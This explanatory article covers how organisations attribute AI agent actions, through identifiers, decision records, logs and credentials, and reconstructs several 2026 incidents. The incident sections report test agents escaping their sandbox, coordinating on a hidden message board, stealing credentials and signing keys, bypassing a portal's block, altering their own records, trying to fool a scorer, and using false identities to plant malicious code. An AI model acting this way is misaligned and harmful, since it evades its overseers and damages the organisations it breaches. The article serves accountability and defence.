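# Knowing which AI agent did what, under which policy and permissions: visibility compared with log collection

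## What visibility means and how it differs from keeping logs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting through software tools and online services, with little human supervision. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. Once an organisation runs more than a few agents, somebody will eventually have to establish which agent took an action and who had authorised it. The organisation can collect records of activity and work this out from them, or it can build its systems so that no action runs until they have established which agent is acting and who authorised the action. People call both arrangements "visibility", although they establish different things.

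### Agents, tool calls and authority

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes text in and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the software around the model. A "harness" turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input, and a "scaffold" gives the model tools and memory. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats the process. An organisation can run many copies of one agent at once, and each running copy, with its own task, memory and credentials, is an agent instance. If nine copies of an invoice assistant are running, the name "invoice assistant" is not enough to identify which one took an action.

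A tool call is an agent's request for an outside system to read, write, send, pay or compute something. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the tool call as the moment when a system must settle questions of authority, because the model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal and some other component has to decide whether the call may go ahead. The enforcement point is the component that every tool call must pass through and that can stop it.

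A principal is a person, organisation or agent whose authority counts in that decision. There are usually several, which Surapani and colleagues arrange in layers: the person who starts the task, the organisation that operates the agent, the agent that plans the work, the sub-agents that carry out parts of it, and the services that receive the calls. The layers can conflict. A user may ask for something the operator forbids, or an operator may connect a tool that a given user has no right to use. The delegation chain is the ordered list of principals through which authority reached the agent that acts.

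Agents prove who they are, or what they may do, by presenting a credential. Many credentials are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. The most common kind is an API key, a secret string that a program sends with its request. A service that receives the right key cannot tell the intended agent from an intruder with a copy. Even perfect proof of an agent's identity does not establish whether it may make a particular payment for a particular person on a particular day.

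That second matter involves both permissions and policy. A permission is something an agent can do, such as create payments. A policy is a specific version of a rule that sets which uses are acceptable, such as payments of up to 2,000 euros to suppliers already on file. The two can easily differ. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives the example of a network rule that lets an agent reach a payments service but doesn't specify which payments it may make. Limits also accumulate along the delegation chain. If a manager who may approve 5,000 euros delegates a job with a limit of 2,000, the agent at the end of the chain should be able to approve only 2,000. An agent's effective permissions are what it can do at the moment of an action, after all such limits apply.

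### The definition of visibility

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the usual starting point, defines visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" certain AI agents are used. It separates visibility from explainability, which concerns whether anyone can understand why an AI system produced a particular output. The "why" in the definition refers to the purpose an agent is used for, such as settling invoices, not to the computation inside the model. An organisation can therefore have complete visibility into an agent whose inner workings nobody understands. Most of the engineering in this field depends on this possibility, because it lets people govern agents without first solving the harder scientific problem of explainability.

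Chan and colleagues propose three kinds of measure. The first is the agent identifier, a mark on an agent's output that indicates whether an agent is involved and possibly which one. For a request to an online service, the identifier could be a simple header. In the blog post *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan gives the example of a bank transaction in which the company running the agent sends the bank a unique ID for it. An identifier can also point to an "agent card" with details including who the user is, what tools and permissions the agent has, and what goal it is pursuing. For the goal, Chan and colleagues suggest recording both what the user specified and what the system appears to be achieving, which allows for the two to differ. Their long list of card entries does not include the version of the policy in force.

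The second measure is real-time monitoring, in which software (or, less often, a person) examines an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks problems. It does not require storing the activity. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging service that deletes abusive messages without keeping a copy of the chat. Some business customers want monitoring without storage because they do not want a supplier to hold records of their confidential work.

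The third is the activity log, a record of what an agent or service did, written as it happens or afterwards. Logs can cover tool calls, memory, intermediate reasoning or only the actions above some threshold of importance. The company running the agent can keep a log to help it understand the agent's behaviour, and the service the agent calls can keep one to help it understand the agent's effects on the service.

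Legal scholarship has taken up the same three measures. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) makes visibility one of three principles for regulating agents, alongside inclusivity and liability. Both works are written for a wide audience, including regulators who want to know how much a whole economy relies on agents. An organisation that runs its own agents has the narrower and more exacting need to account for single actions. The three measures are a slightly awkward division for that purpose, because someone may or may not check an identifier before an action runs. Chan and colleagues note that a service could reject requests that lack an identifier, which would make the identifier part of a control.

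### Six questions about one action

Accounting for a single action comes down to six questions.

1. Which agent acted? The answer has to be an agent instance, since a product name covers many.
2. For whom did it act? The answer is the delegation chain, back to a person or organisation.
3. What did it do? This includes the details that matter, such as payee and amount.
4. Under which policy, in which version?
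5. With which effective permissions at that moment?
6. For what purpose?

Other lists in the literature are close to this one. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for building governance into agent systems, covers who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, which tool it called, under whose authority and against which constraints. The distinction between the planning agent and the executing agent is useful, and the delegation chain can record it. *SARC* leaves out purpose, which Surapani and colleagues include as the question "for what task". Purpose is the hardest of the six to establish, because an organisation can record the stated purpose and still not know whether the agent served it.

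An invented example will make the questions concrete. Alice works in accounts. She asks an AI assistant to settle the approved supplier invoices. The assistant passes the job to a payment sub-agent, which pays one supplier 1,800 euros at 14:02. An ordinary activity log might hold this line about it:

```
14:02:07  account=finance-agents  action=payment.create
          payee=supplier-311  amount=1800.00 EUR  status=ok
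```

Now suppose that the company has an enforcement point, and that it writes an entry before it lets the payment through. Such an entry is a decision record:

```
time         14:02:06
agent        payment agent, instance 17
chain        Alice (accounts) > assistant, instance 4
             > payment agent, instance 17
request      pay 1,800.00 EUR to supplier-311
permissions  pay suppliers on file, up to 2,000 EUR each
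policy       payments policy, version 12
stated task  settle approved supplier invoices
verdict      allow
```

An investigator can answer the third question well from the log line. On this point it is better than the decision record, because "status=ok" is evidence that the payment went through, and a record written a second earlier cannot contain that. The log line has no answers to the other five questions, but the investigator could try to infer them from other sources. The company's change history might show which payments policy applied that afternoon. The account's settings would show its permissions, assuming nobody had changed them since. Alice's chat with the assistant, if somebody kept it, would suggest that she made the request. Each of these inferences may well be right, but one wrong assumption about a date or a setting would invalidate it.

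### Fixed before, or inferred afterwards

With visibility by design, an action cannot run until its agent, authority, permissions and policy are established. Log collection alone lets the action run without establishing them, so investigators must infer them afterwards. The test, applied separately to each of the six questions, is whether the answer was fixed before the action ran.

Anyone can add the agent's identity to the log line, and it is a good idea, but visibility still differs from logging because the identity has to come from somewhere. If instance 17 has its own identifier that other software can check, somebody issued it before the payment, so the first question was settled in advance. If the line merely repeats a name that the agent supplied for itself, it records a claim without proof. Logging can't verify anything that the rest of the system hadn't established when the line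 was written. Most real systems will be mixed. For example, the agent's identity might be fixed in advance while the policy version has to be guessed afterward.

Visibility also requires records from the run itself, because even a careful configuration shows only what an agent could do, not what it did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes records that exist before a run, records of the steps taken so far during it, and the record of the finished run. For example, a company might set a rule in January that its payment agents may spend up to 2,000 euros. That rule contains nothing about a particular payment at 14:02. That information is in the decision record, which the enforcement point writes for that one request during the run, before the payment happens.

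Zhao constructs a case in which the difference matters. A firm's agent sends documents by email, and the firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment beforehand, through a server that the agent does not control. The agent's own log has entries for two such emails under the same user's name. One entry refers to an approval, and the server's log shows that the user granted it for that recipient and attachment at 10:02:11, three seconds before the agent logged the email. The other entry contains only a confirmation recorded by the agent's chat window, and the server has no approval for that email. If the server's log is complete, the second email broke the policy. Someone reading only the agent's log would see a sign of human consent next to both emails.

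### Why more of the same log does not help

The log line in Alice's case is weak because it gives an account name, which several agents can share. Suppose 40 agents share the account "finance-agents". Based on the log line alone, any of them could have made the payment. The company's schedule of running jobs shows that 6 of the 40 were active in the minute from 14:02. Without more evidence, a guess at which of the six made the payment has a one in six chance of being right.

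Pulling more log lines of the same kind does not help identify which of the six agents made the payment. Write P(L | i) for the probability that the log would contain line L if agent i had made the payment. Every agent uses the same account, so each would have produced the same line, and P(L | i) is equal for all six. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, the odds between them therefore stay the same, however many such lines are collected. Finding a second payment from another minute and looking for agents that were active both times does not help either. That works only if the same agent made both payments, which cannot be determined from a shared account.

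Zhao proves a general version of this. If two different histories would leave identical records, and a statement is true in one but false in the other, no reliable rule that reads only those records can determine whether the statement is true. This holds for any number of records. To narrow the six candidates to one, the company needs evidence that would have been different if another agent had acted, such as a separate credential for each instance.

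There may be more than six candidates. In another part of Zhao's email case, a mail gateway shows four messages from the agent's account, while the agent's log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that nobody logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. *Five Primitives* makes the same point about the common shortcut of lending an agent an employee's credentials, which makes it impossible to separate the agent's actions from the employee's in later logs. If Alice can use "finance-agents" too, she is a seventh, human candidate.

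Sometimes another company has the missing evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an attacked service that can see accounts and network traffic, while the vendor whose model drives the agent holds detailed logs tied to a customer. Neither has a quick way to match its records to the other's. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They qualify the figure with "if representative", a caution that matters because it comes from a single industry survey. They also argue that an action with a valid credential but no traceable sponsor is more dangerous than one with no credential at all, because it passes every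 formal check and looks legitimate.

### Why logs are still necessary

Even a well-built system needs logs, because an enforcement point can test a request only against rules that somebody has already written. Nobody can list every harmful thing an agent might do, and people learn of new ones largely by reading records of what agents did. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about real-time monitoring, which requires an immediate decision and so finds only problems that can be recognised on the spot. It suits clear rules, such as limits on tools or caps on usage. Better policy checking would not solve this, because a policy reflects only what people knew when they wrote it.

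Some harms are also invisible in any single action. Chan and colleagues imagine a company telling an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term, leaving it to read CVs, conduct interviews and make offers. Each decision might look reasonable and comply with policy. A bias against some group of applicants would appear only across many decisions, perhaps only across many companies, and possibly years later. Finding it would require logs that are kept for longer than the agent existed and can be joined to those of whatever agent took over its work. Similarly, thousands of agents moving money quickly between accounts at once could overload a system, even though one agent doing so may be harmless.

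Alice's payment can go wrong in this way too. Suppose somebody slipped a forged supplier invoice into the approved pile, and the supplier's bank details on file had been changed the week before. The decision record would be accurate in every field, showing the right agent, the right chain, a payment under the ceiling and a verdict that followed the policy, even though the money went to a thief. The logs of which documents the assistant opened and who edited the supplier file would help here.

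Kolt points out that developers can design AI agents to produce detailed records of their activities automatically, which human agents do not do, and that this makes an AI agent's actions in some respects easier to read than a person's. He also notes that monitoring identifies problems but does not itself prevent them. Similarly, a log does not prevent a loss if nobody reads it until the money has left the account.

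Each approach therefore supplies something the other lacks. Decision records identify the agent behind a log entry. If the payment service stores the decision record's number with its log entry for 14:02, the company can narrow the six candidates to one and trace every later entry with that number to an agent and a delegation chain. Logs help the company write new rules for the enforcement point. After the forged invoice, for example, it might block payments for seven days after a change of bank details. It could write that rule only because somebody reconstructed the fraud from the logs.

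Comparing decision records with the bank's list of payments also exposes failures that neither reveals alone. Zhao recommends matching an agent's log, in both directions, against a record that the agent does not write, and the same procedure works here. A payment with no decision record means that something bypassed the enforcement point or that a record is missing. An approved request with no matching payment means that the payment failed or that the bank's list is incomplete. The bank's list is needed because the enforcement point has no record of an agent that bypassed it.

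Keeping both takes money and storage, and it concentrates personal data about people like Alice. If an organisation starts with only one for these reasons, it cannot add the other in time for a past action such as the payment at 14:02. The company cannot issue instance 17 an identity retroactively or recover a document log it never kept.

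## How long it took to identify the agents in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies had detailed logs, but they did not discover until July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, that they were investigating the same agents. In another case, OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that one of its agents had entered the agency's system. A British team contained a third incident within an hour. Missing log entries explain little of the difference in these times.

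### What OpenAI knew and when

OpenAI described the Hugging Face case in a technical report dated August 26, 2026. The report contains several admissions that reflect badly on OpenAI, even though a company has reasons to describe its own failure favourably. The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research also studied the period from July 7 to July 13.

Agents wrote their first unexpected file on April 20, to Artifactory, an internal service meant to supply them with software packages. OpenAI seems to have worked out this date only much later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronology based on a talk OpenAI gave on August 5, in which the first such write is on May 8. OpenAI had either not yet found the April file or left it out of the talk.

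By mid-May, agents were using Artifactory to leave each other notes, and OpenAI came to call this a message board. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using it and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an agent probing the internal network. The on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, the test that was also responsible for the intrusion. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The staff also found the message board, and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists both episodes among the signals that OpenAI failed to act on.

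Late on July 4 the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. Responders opened a security incident on July 5. They found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories, and plug-ins that could run commands, which together indicated that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Revoking the credentials suggests that they held agents responsible, though OpenAI does not say so outright.

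They could explain well what had happened inside one server, but knew little beyond that. The on-call staff had found the message board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know it existed or see how much it mattered that agents were communicating.

The company rebuilt the server on July 6 and removed the shared reader credentials, which many agents had used, by design, to fetch packages. It reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer the same day. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents were on the internet again.

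The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests involving Artifactory. Responders traced the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs at 17:37. They still had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face.

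### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face, the victim, had plenty of evidence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attacker log of more than 17,000 events, which the company analysed with its own AI agents in hours instead of days. Its later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a count of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Investigators recovered these from logs that the attacking agent had left on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs, and matched them with the platform's own logs.

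This showed Hugging Face in great detail what the attacker did. Hugging Face also correctly recognised that an autonomous system of agents was doing it. But it could not tell which model powered the agents, and thought it might be either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had broken or an openly available model without restrictions. In fact, an AI company was running its own models with reduced safeguards in a test, and no human attacker was involved. Recording more events of the same kind would probably not have revealed this, because a hostile operator's agents could have left much the same trail.

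### The match of July 20

The evidence connecting the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion came from an account they had been using to store files at an outside service, which OpenAI refers to only as Organization 1. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the account and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in its own response to the intrusion, and that its investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21.

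It is worth checking how far each clue went towards the six questions about an action.

Hugging Face knew that an attacker had taken the credentials, and OpenAI now had them among its agents' files, so both companies were probably looking at the same theft. The credentials also showed some of the agents' permissions, namely which systems the agents could open, but because they were bearer credentials, they did not identify the holder.

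The hostname was evidence of which organisation the agents were acting for, but it was weak evidence by itself. OpenAI's responders had found signs on July 5 that someone had taken over the service it named, and an outside intruder using that service would have left the same name in Hugging Face's records.

The outside account linked the two sets of records because it appeared in both. It belonged to an ordinary user of Organization 1 whose credential had leaked onto the internet, where the agents found it. An investigator who assumed that the registered owner was responsible would have accused someone who was not involved.

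Any one of the three could have had another explanation. Together with what OpenAI had learned on July 19 about its own test agents, they made another explanation unlikely. But they established only that OpenAI's agents were involved. They could not show which agent instance had taken a given step. They also could not show which network rules had applied to that instance, because the rules varied by task.

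The detail came from OpenAI's own transcripts, the step-by-step record of each run. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, and that 700 of those agents went on to take part in the attack. Because each run had its own transcript, the investigators could follow individual agents, such as the one that found Hugging Face credentials and designed the malicious upload that hundreds of others then used. They had to allow for agents' attempts to alter records of their own actions.

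Even then, the agents' purpose remained in dispute. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the answers to the test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The two accounts appeared on the same day, and both drew on reasoning the models had written out as they worked.

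### The Medicare portal

The Australian case was technically simpler but involved a much longer delay. On June 18, the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicines. The agent got around the block and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by August 12, after a review of past agent runs. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, which operates the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness on September 15, and the prime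 minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the usual count of 84 days, from June 18 to September 10. It was already June 19 in Australia when the agent got in, so the actual time was nearer 83 days. Neither OpenAI nor the agency knew of the intrusion for at most the first 55 days, up to August 12. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days while the agency still did not.

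Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began the review only after the Hugging Face case. The records of the June run had evidently survived and were good enough to identify the agent's task and actions, but nobody had examined them for that purpose. The amount of data may help explain why. By October, OpenAI was working through about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents, at a cost of more than 500,000 US dollars a day, and had notified over 100 organisations, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that the review goes back to November 2025.

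The 29 days have a different cause. OpenAI told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*) that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told the Australian inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, and that it is better to do so with partial information than to wait. He is surely right, because the agency could have closed the hole after reading one accurate sentence about it, without knowing why the agent had acted.

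Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. According to the email, the agent had entered through the public interface without an account or password, so the agency had no account name to start from. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also cover why its own systems had missed the breach.

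Even after the email, the government had incomplete information about the incident. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), which misdates the access to July, quotes the minister responsible as saying that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on September 22. The prime minister assumed that the research had a commercial reason, but OpenAI called it an internal evaluation. Officials could not settle this by examining the portal, because the agent's instructions were at OpenAI.

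### Two more cases, and the dates side by side

On July 30 Anthropic, another large AI developer, disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The earliest breach therefore went at least three months without public disclosure. In October an Anthropic representative told the Australian inquiry that the company knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

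The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, handled one incident quickly, according to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine. An agent in one of its tests tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented false identities to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. Monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the team contained the incident within an hour.

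| Incident | Event | Detection | Attribution | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in OpenAI's own Artifactory | First write April 20 | Around May 26 | June 27, to a test | July 6, to Artifactory's developer |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 16, by Hugging Face | July 20 | July 20 to Hugging Face, July 21 to the public |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12, by OpenAI | By August 12 | September 10 |
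| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | By July 30 | By July 30 | July 30, to the public |
| UK AI Security Institute test | During a test | During the test | By containment, within an hour | – |

The suspicious data was leaving the institute's own test system, so its team hardly had to ask whose agent was responsible. OpenAI's on-call staff were in the same position on June 27, when an alert came from inside their own network and they traced it to a test. Both teams identified the source quickly, though one shut the activity down and the other let it run. Attribution became slow only when the agents' actions and the records that explained them were in different organisations.

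### Whether better identity would have prevented the delay

After incidents like these, security specialists tend to recommend better identities for agents. Infosecurity Magazine recommends a unique identity and a named owner for each agent. The Hugging Face case partly supports this. The agents' shared Artifactory credential created the same ambiguity as the "finance-agents" account in Alice's company. If each instance had had its own credential, investigators could have traced a suspicious file directly to the run that wrote it.

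It is less clear that this would have saved many days. On June 27 the staff knew which test to stop, so a list of individual agents would have added little to that decision. Before then, changing permissions would have been more useful. OpenAI supplied the shared credentials so that agents could fetch packages, but agents could also use them to write messages to each other without exploiting any flaw. Software that rejected such writes would have blocked the message board in that form without identifying which agent made the request.

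Removing the shared credentials did not solve the problem either. Willison notes that the agents' new channel, from July 8, ran through a part of Artifactory that required no authentication. Issuing better credentials has no effect when a service doesn't require any. The same applies to the Medicare portal.

Stolen credentials are a harder problem. On July 10 an agent found 14 valid credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them on the message board for the other agents. Hugging Face's systems would have accepted each credential as genuine and recorded its owner's name. Even if OpenAI had given all its agents perfect identities, this would not have changed, because an agent using someone else's credential doesn't need to present its own. A scheme that relies on the credential alone then identifies an innocent person with apparent certainty.

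The agents went further inside OpenAI's network. On July 13 they stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign credentials and made an administrator credential, which the service accepted. On July 19, between the first alert and the order to stop the test, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written before these details were public, recommended narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and monitoring of how machine identities behave. Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential works, but anyone who holds the signing key can make a new one.

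Agent identity might have helped most on July 16. If OpenAI had been able to tie each outgoing request to an agent instance, it could have searched for contact with Hugging Face as soon as it read the disclosure. OpenAI had listed insufficient attribution of a model's network actions among the risks its controls were supposed to address. But somebody would have had to think of searching, and on July 17 the company was asking whether it was a victim. Comparing hostnames and account names with Hugging Face that day might have produced the answer up to three days sooner, without a new identity system.

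### What OpenAI says its new monitoring would have done

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Its report gives no test results to support this estimate, and the company designed the system after learning what to look for. The system checks models' written reasoning and tool calls for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI used to apply such monitoring mainly to its internal coding agents and now aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

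A tool had already alerted staff two weeks in advance, so paging them a day in advance is not clearly an improvement. The change to what happens after an alert may matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts go to people on duty around the clock. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, staff should have stopped the test after the June 27 alert, if it had counted as severe enough, because they had found that the activity was real. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

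OpenAI also plans changes to address the breakdown of July 5, when information inside the company did not reach the people in charge. It intends to define which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may halt a test. It is also extending a common monitoring standard across its research systems and adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent interacts with them.

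Finally, the company is building tools to find and halt tests by workload, type of agent or task. These would have let responders stop all the ExploitGym agents at once, as they needed to on July 19. But responders could not use them to identify which of the 1,200 agents had posted a particular stolen credential, and in its published plan the company does not commit to giving each agent instance its own credential.

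## Giving every agent an identity that can be checked

To tie an action to one running agent, an organisation has to give the agent a name before it starts and a way to prove that name to other software. Engineers have done this for ordinary programs for years, and most of their methods work for agents too. Deciding what the name should refer to is harder, because two copies of the same agent can behave quite differently.

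### What the name refers to

A name can refer to a model, an agent type or an agent instance. An agent type is a particular combination of model, prompt, tools and configuration.

| The name refers to | In Alice's company | What it can attribute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model behind the payment agent | A flaw common to every agent built on the model | Which organisation and which agent used it |
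| Agent type | The payment agent, with its prompt, tools and settings | A fault that arrived with a particular version | Which running copy acted |
| Agent instance | Payment agent, instance 17 | A single payment | Whether other copies have the same fault |

Suppose instance 17 pays a supplier twice. The company can use the instance identifier to stop that copy and read the transcript of its run. It needs the agent type to find out which other copies might make the same mistake. If agents of several types make the mistake, the model they share may be the cause. A record should therefore contain the instance identifier and link it to the agent type and model.

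In *When your agent does something bad*, a blog post for practitioners, Hill recommends attaching six fields to every action. They identify the build, the run, the party accountable for the agent's existence, its day-to-day operator, the customer it is working for, and the action's place in the chain of calls. Hill believes most systems record one or two of the six, but gives no figures.

It isn't always obvious where one instance ends and another begins. An agent may pause overnight and resume on a different machine with the same memory, or split into two copies with a common past. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed. A cautious rule is to issue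 a new instance identifier for every task and never reuse it. If the company gave the number 17 to a different agent next week, an investigator could examine the wrong run.

### A type identifier that changes with the agent

People usually identify an agent type by a name such as "support-agent-v2". Hill describes how somebody can later swap the model and edit the prompt, leaving the new version running under the old name. Hill proposes computing the identifier from the configuration with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single character produces a different one.

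For the payment agent, the calculation might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
model      vendor-model-2026-08-14
prompt     a41c...
tools      09be...
harness    e7d2...
settings   5530...
type id    7c1e...    (hash of the five lines above)
```

Adding a sentence to the prompt changes both the prompt's hash and the type identifier. Hill's version is one hash over everything. Hashing each part separately as well lets an investigator see that two versions of an agent differ only in their prompts. The company must also keep the files, because nobody can recover a prompt from its hash.

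The software that starts the agent should compute the hash from the files it is about to load, because a hash reported by the agent itself is only an unverified claim. The software also has to write the parts in a fixed order and format, or the same configuration could produce two identifiers. Many prompts contain the date or the user's name, so hashing the filled-in prompt would create a new "type" on every run. It makes sense to hash the template instead and store the inserted values with the instance.

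Much of what affects an agent's behaviour is outside its configuration. An agent with three months of stored notes about suppliers may act differently from a fresh copy with the same type identifier. The company can hash the memory when the instance starts and store the hash in the instance's record, but the memory will change during the run.

Hosted models leave a bigger gap. Most organisations use a model on a vendor's servers, so they can hash the model's name but not the model itself. If the vendor updates the model and keeps the name, the type identifier stays the same. Dated model names help if the vendor freezes each dated version. An organisation can also check for changes by sending the model a fixed set of test questions every day, but the answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so a small change may be hard to distinguish from chance.

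The same problem affects tools. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a paper on authorising agents' tool calls, cites the package postmark-mcp, which had 15 clean releases before its developer added code that stole emails. Upgrading would have changed the type identifier if a company's configuration specified the exact release, but not if it asked for the latest one. A changed identifier would have shown only that something was different, so somebody would still have had to read the new code to find the theft.

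### From registration to revocation

An organisation can give each instance a checkable identity in six steps.

1. Register the agent type before anyone runs it. The entry contains the type identifier, an accountable owner, the team that operates the agent, the machines it may run on and an end date. Without an end date, an agent built for one year's accounts may keep its access long after everyone has forgotten it.
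2. When a new instance starts, compute its type identifier, check it against the registry and assign an instance identifier.
3. Generate a pair of cryptographic keys for the instance. It uses the private key to sign messages and keeps it secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. A central issuer then signs a credential containing the instance identifier, the public key and an expiry time, perhaps five minutes away.
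4. At each connection or request, require the instance to present the credential and prove that it holds the private key.
5. Renew the credential before it expires, but only after checking again that the registration is valid and the instance is running where it should.
6. To revoke the identity, refuse to renew it and mark the instance as revoked in the registry.

A registry controls access only if services reject agents that are not in it. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the access-control vendor Permit.io, reports that the US National Security Agency recommends that developers give each agent its own keys, maintain a trusted registry and deny access to any identity or key outside it.

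A revoked credential usually works until it expires, because services check the issuer's signature themselves without contacting the issuer. A delay of up to five minutes is tolerable for reading documents but long for making payments, so a payment service could also check a list of revoked instances on every call. Renewing short-lived credentials takes little computing power. If 1,000 instances renew every two and a half minutes, the issuer handles about seven requests a second. The more serious drawback is that every agent stops if the issuer fails for more than five minutes.

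Some outside services accept only a long-lived API key. Kodathala's design keeps such keys on a separate machine, where a broker authorises each tool call and then adds the right key. The agent refers to the key by name and never holds it, so the agent cannot leak the key. But the outside service still receives the same key on every call, so the company can identify the agent instance only from its own records.

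### Workload identity and proof of possession

Before issuing a credential, the issuer needs a way to check that the program asking for it is instance 17. If the program needs a password to get the credential, the company then has to protect that password.

Workload identity avoids this by recognising a running program, or workload, from its surroundings. The best-known standard is the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth and colleagues list the two together as one way to identify agents. SPIRE runs a helper program on every machine. The helper first proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider. When a program requests an identity, the helper uses the operating system to look up which user account the program runs under and which software package it came from.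 If these details match a registered entry, the helper gives the program a certificate and a private key, so the program never needs a password.

A SPIFFE name usually identifies a type of agent, because all nine copies of the payment agent share the same software package and user account. To distinguish them, the company has to register each copy separately or record the serial number of each copy's certificate. The method also can't distinguish agents that a platform runs inside one program, because the operating system can identify only the platform. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from an engineer at Anthropic, has the platform sign a statement for each agent, with an identifier that nobody can reassign. Services that trust the platform's published keys then accept the agent, but they rely on the platform to have distinguished its agents correctly.

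Once the instance has a key, it must prove that it holds that key. One method is mutual TLS. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the agent also presents one and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. This proof covers the whole connection. But many companies decrypt traffic at a gateway in front of their services, so those services depend on the gateway to pass on the agent's identity.

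The alternative is DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), an extension of OAuth, the most widely used standard for issuing access tokens. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token. The agent signs a short proof for every request, containing the request type, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks that the signing key matches the fingerprint and that the proof is recent, and it can reject a proof whose number it has seen before. DPoP doesn't sign the content of the request, so on its own it provides no evidence of a payment's amount or payee.

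### What a thief gains from a stolen token

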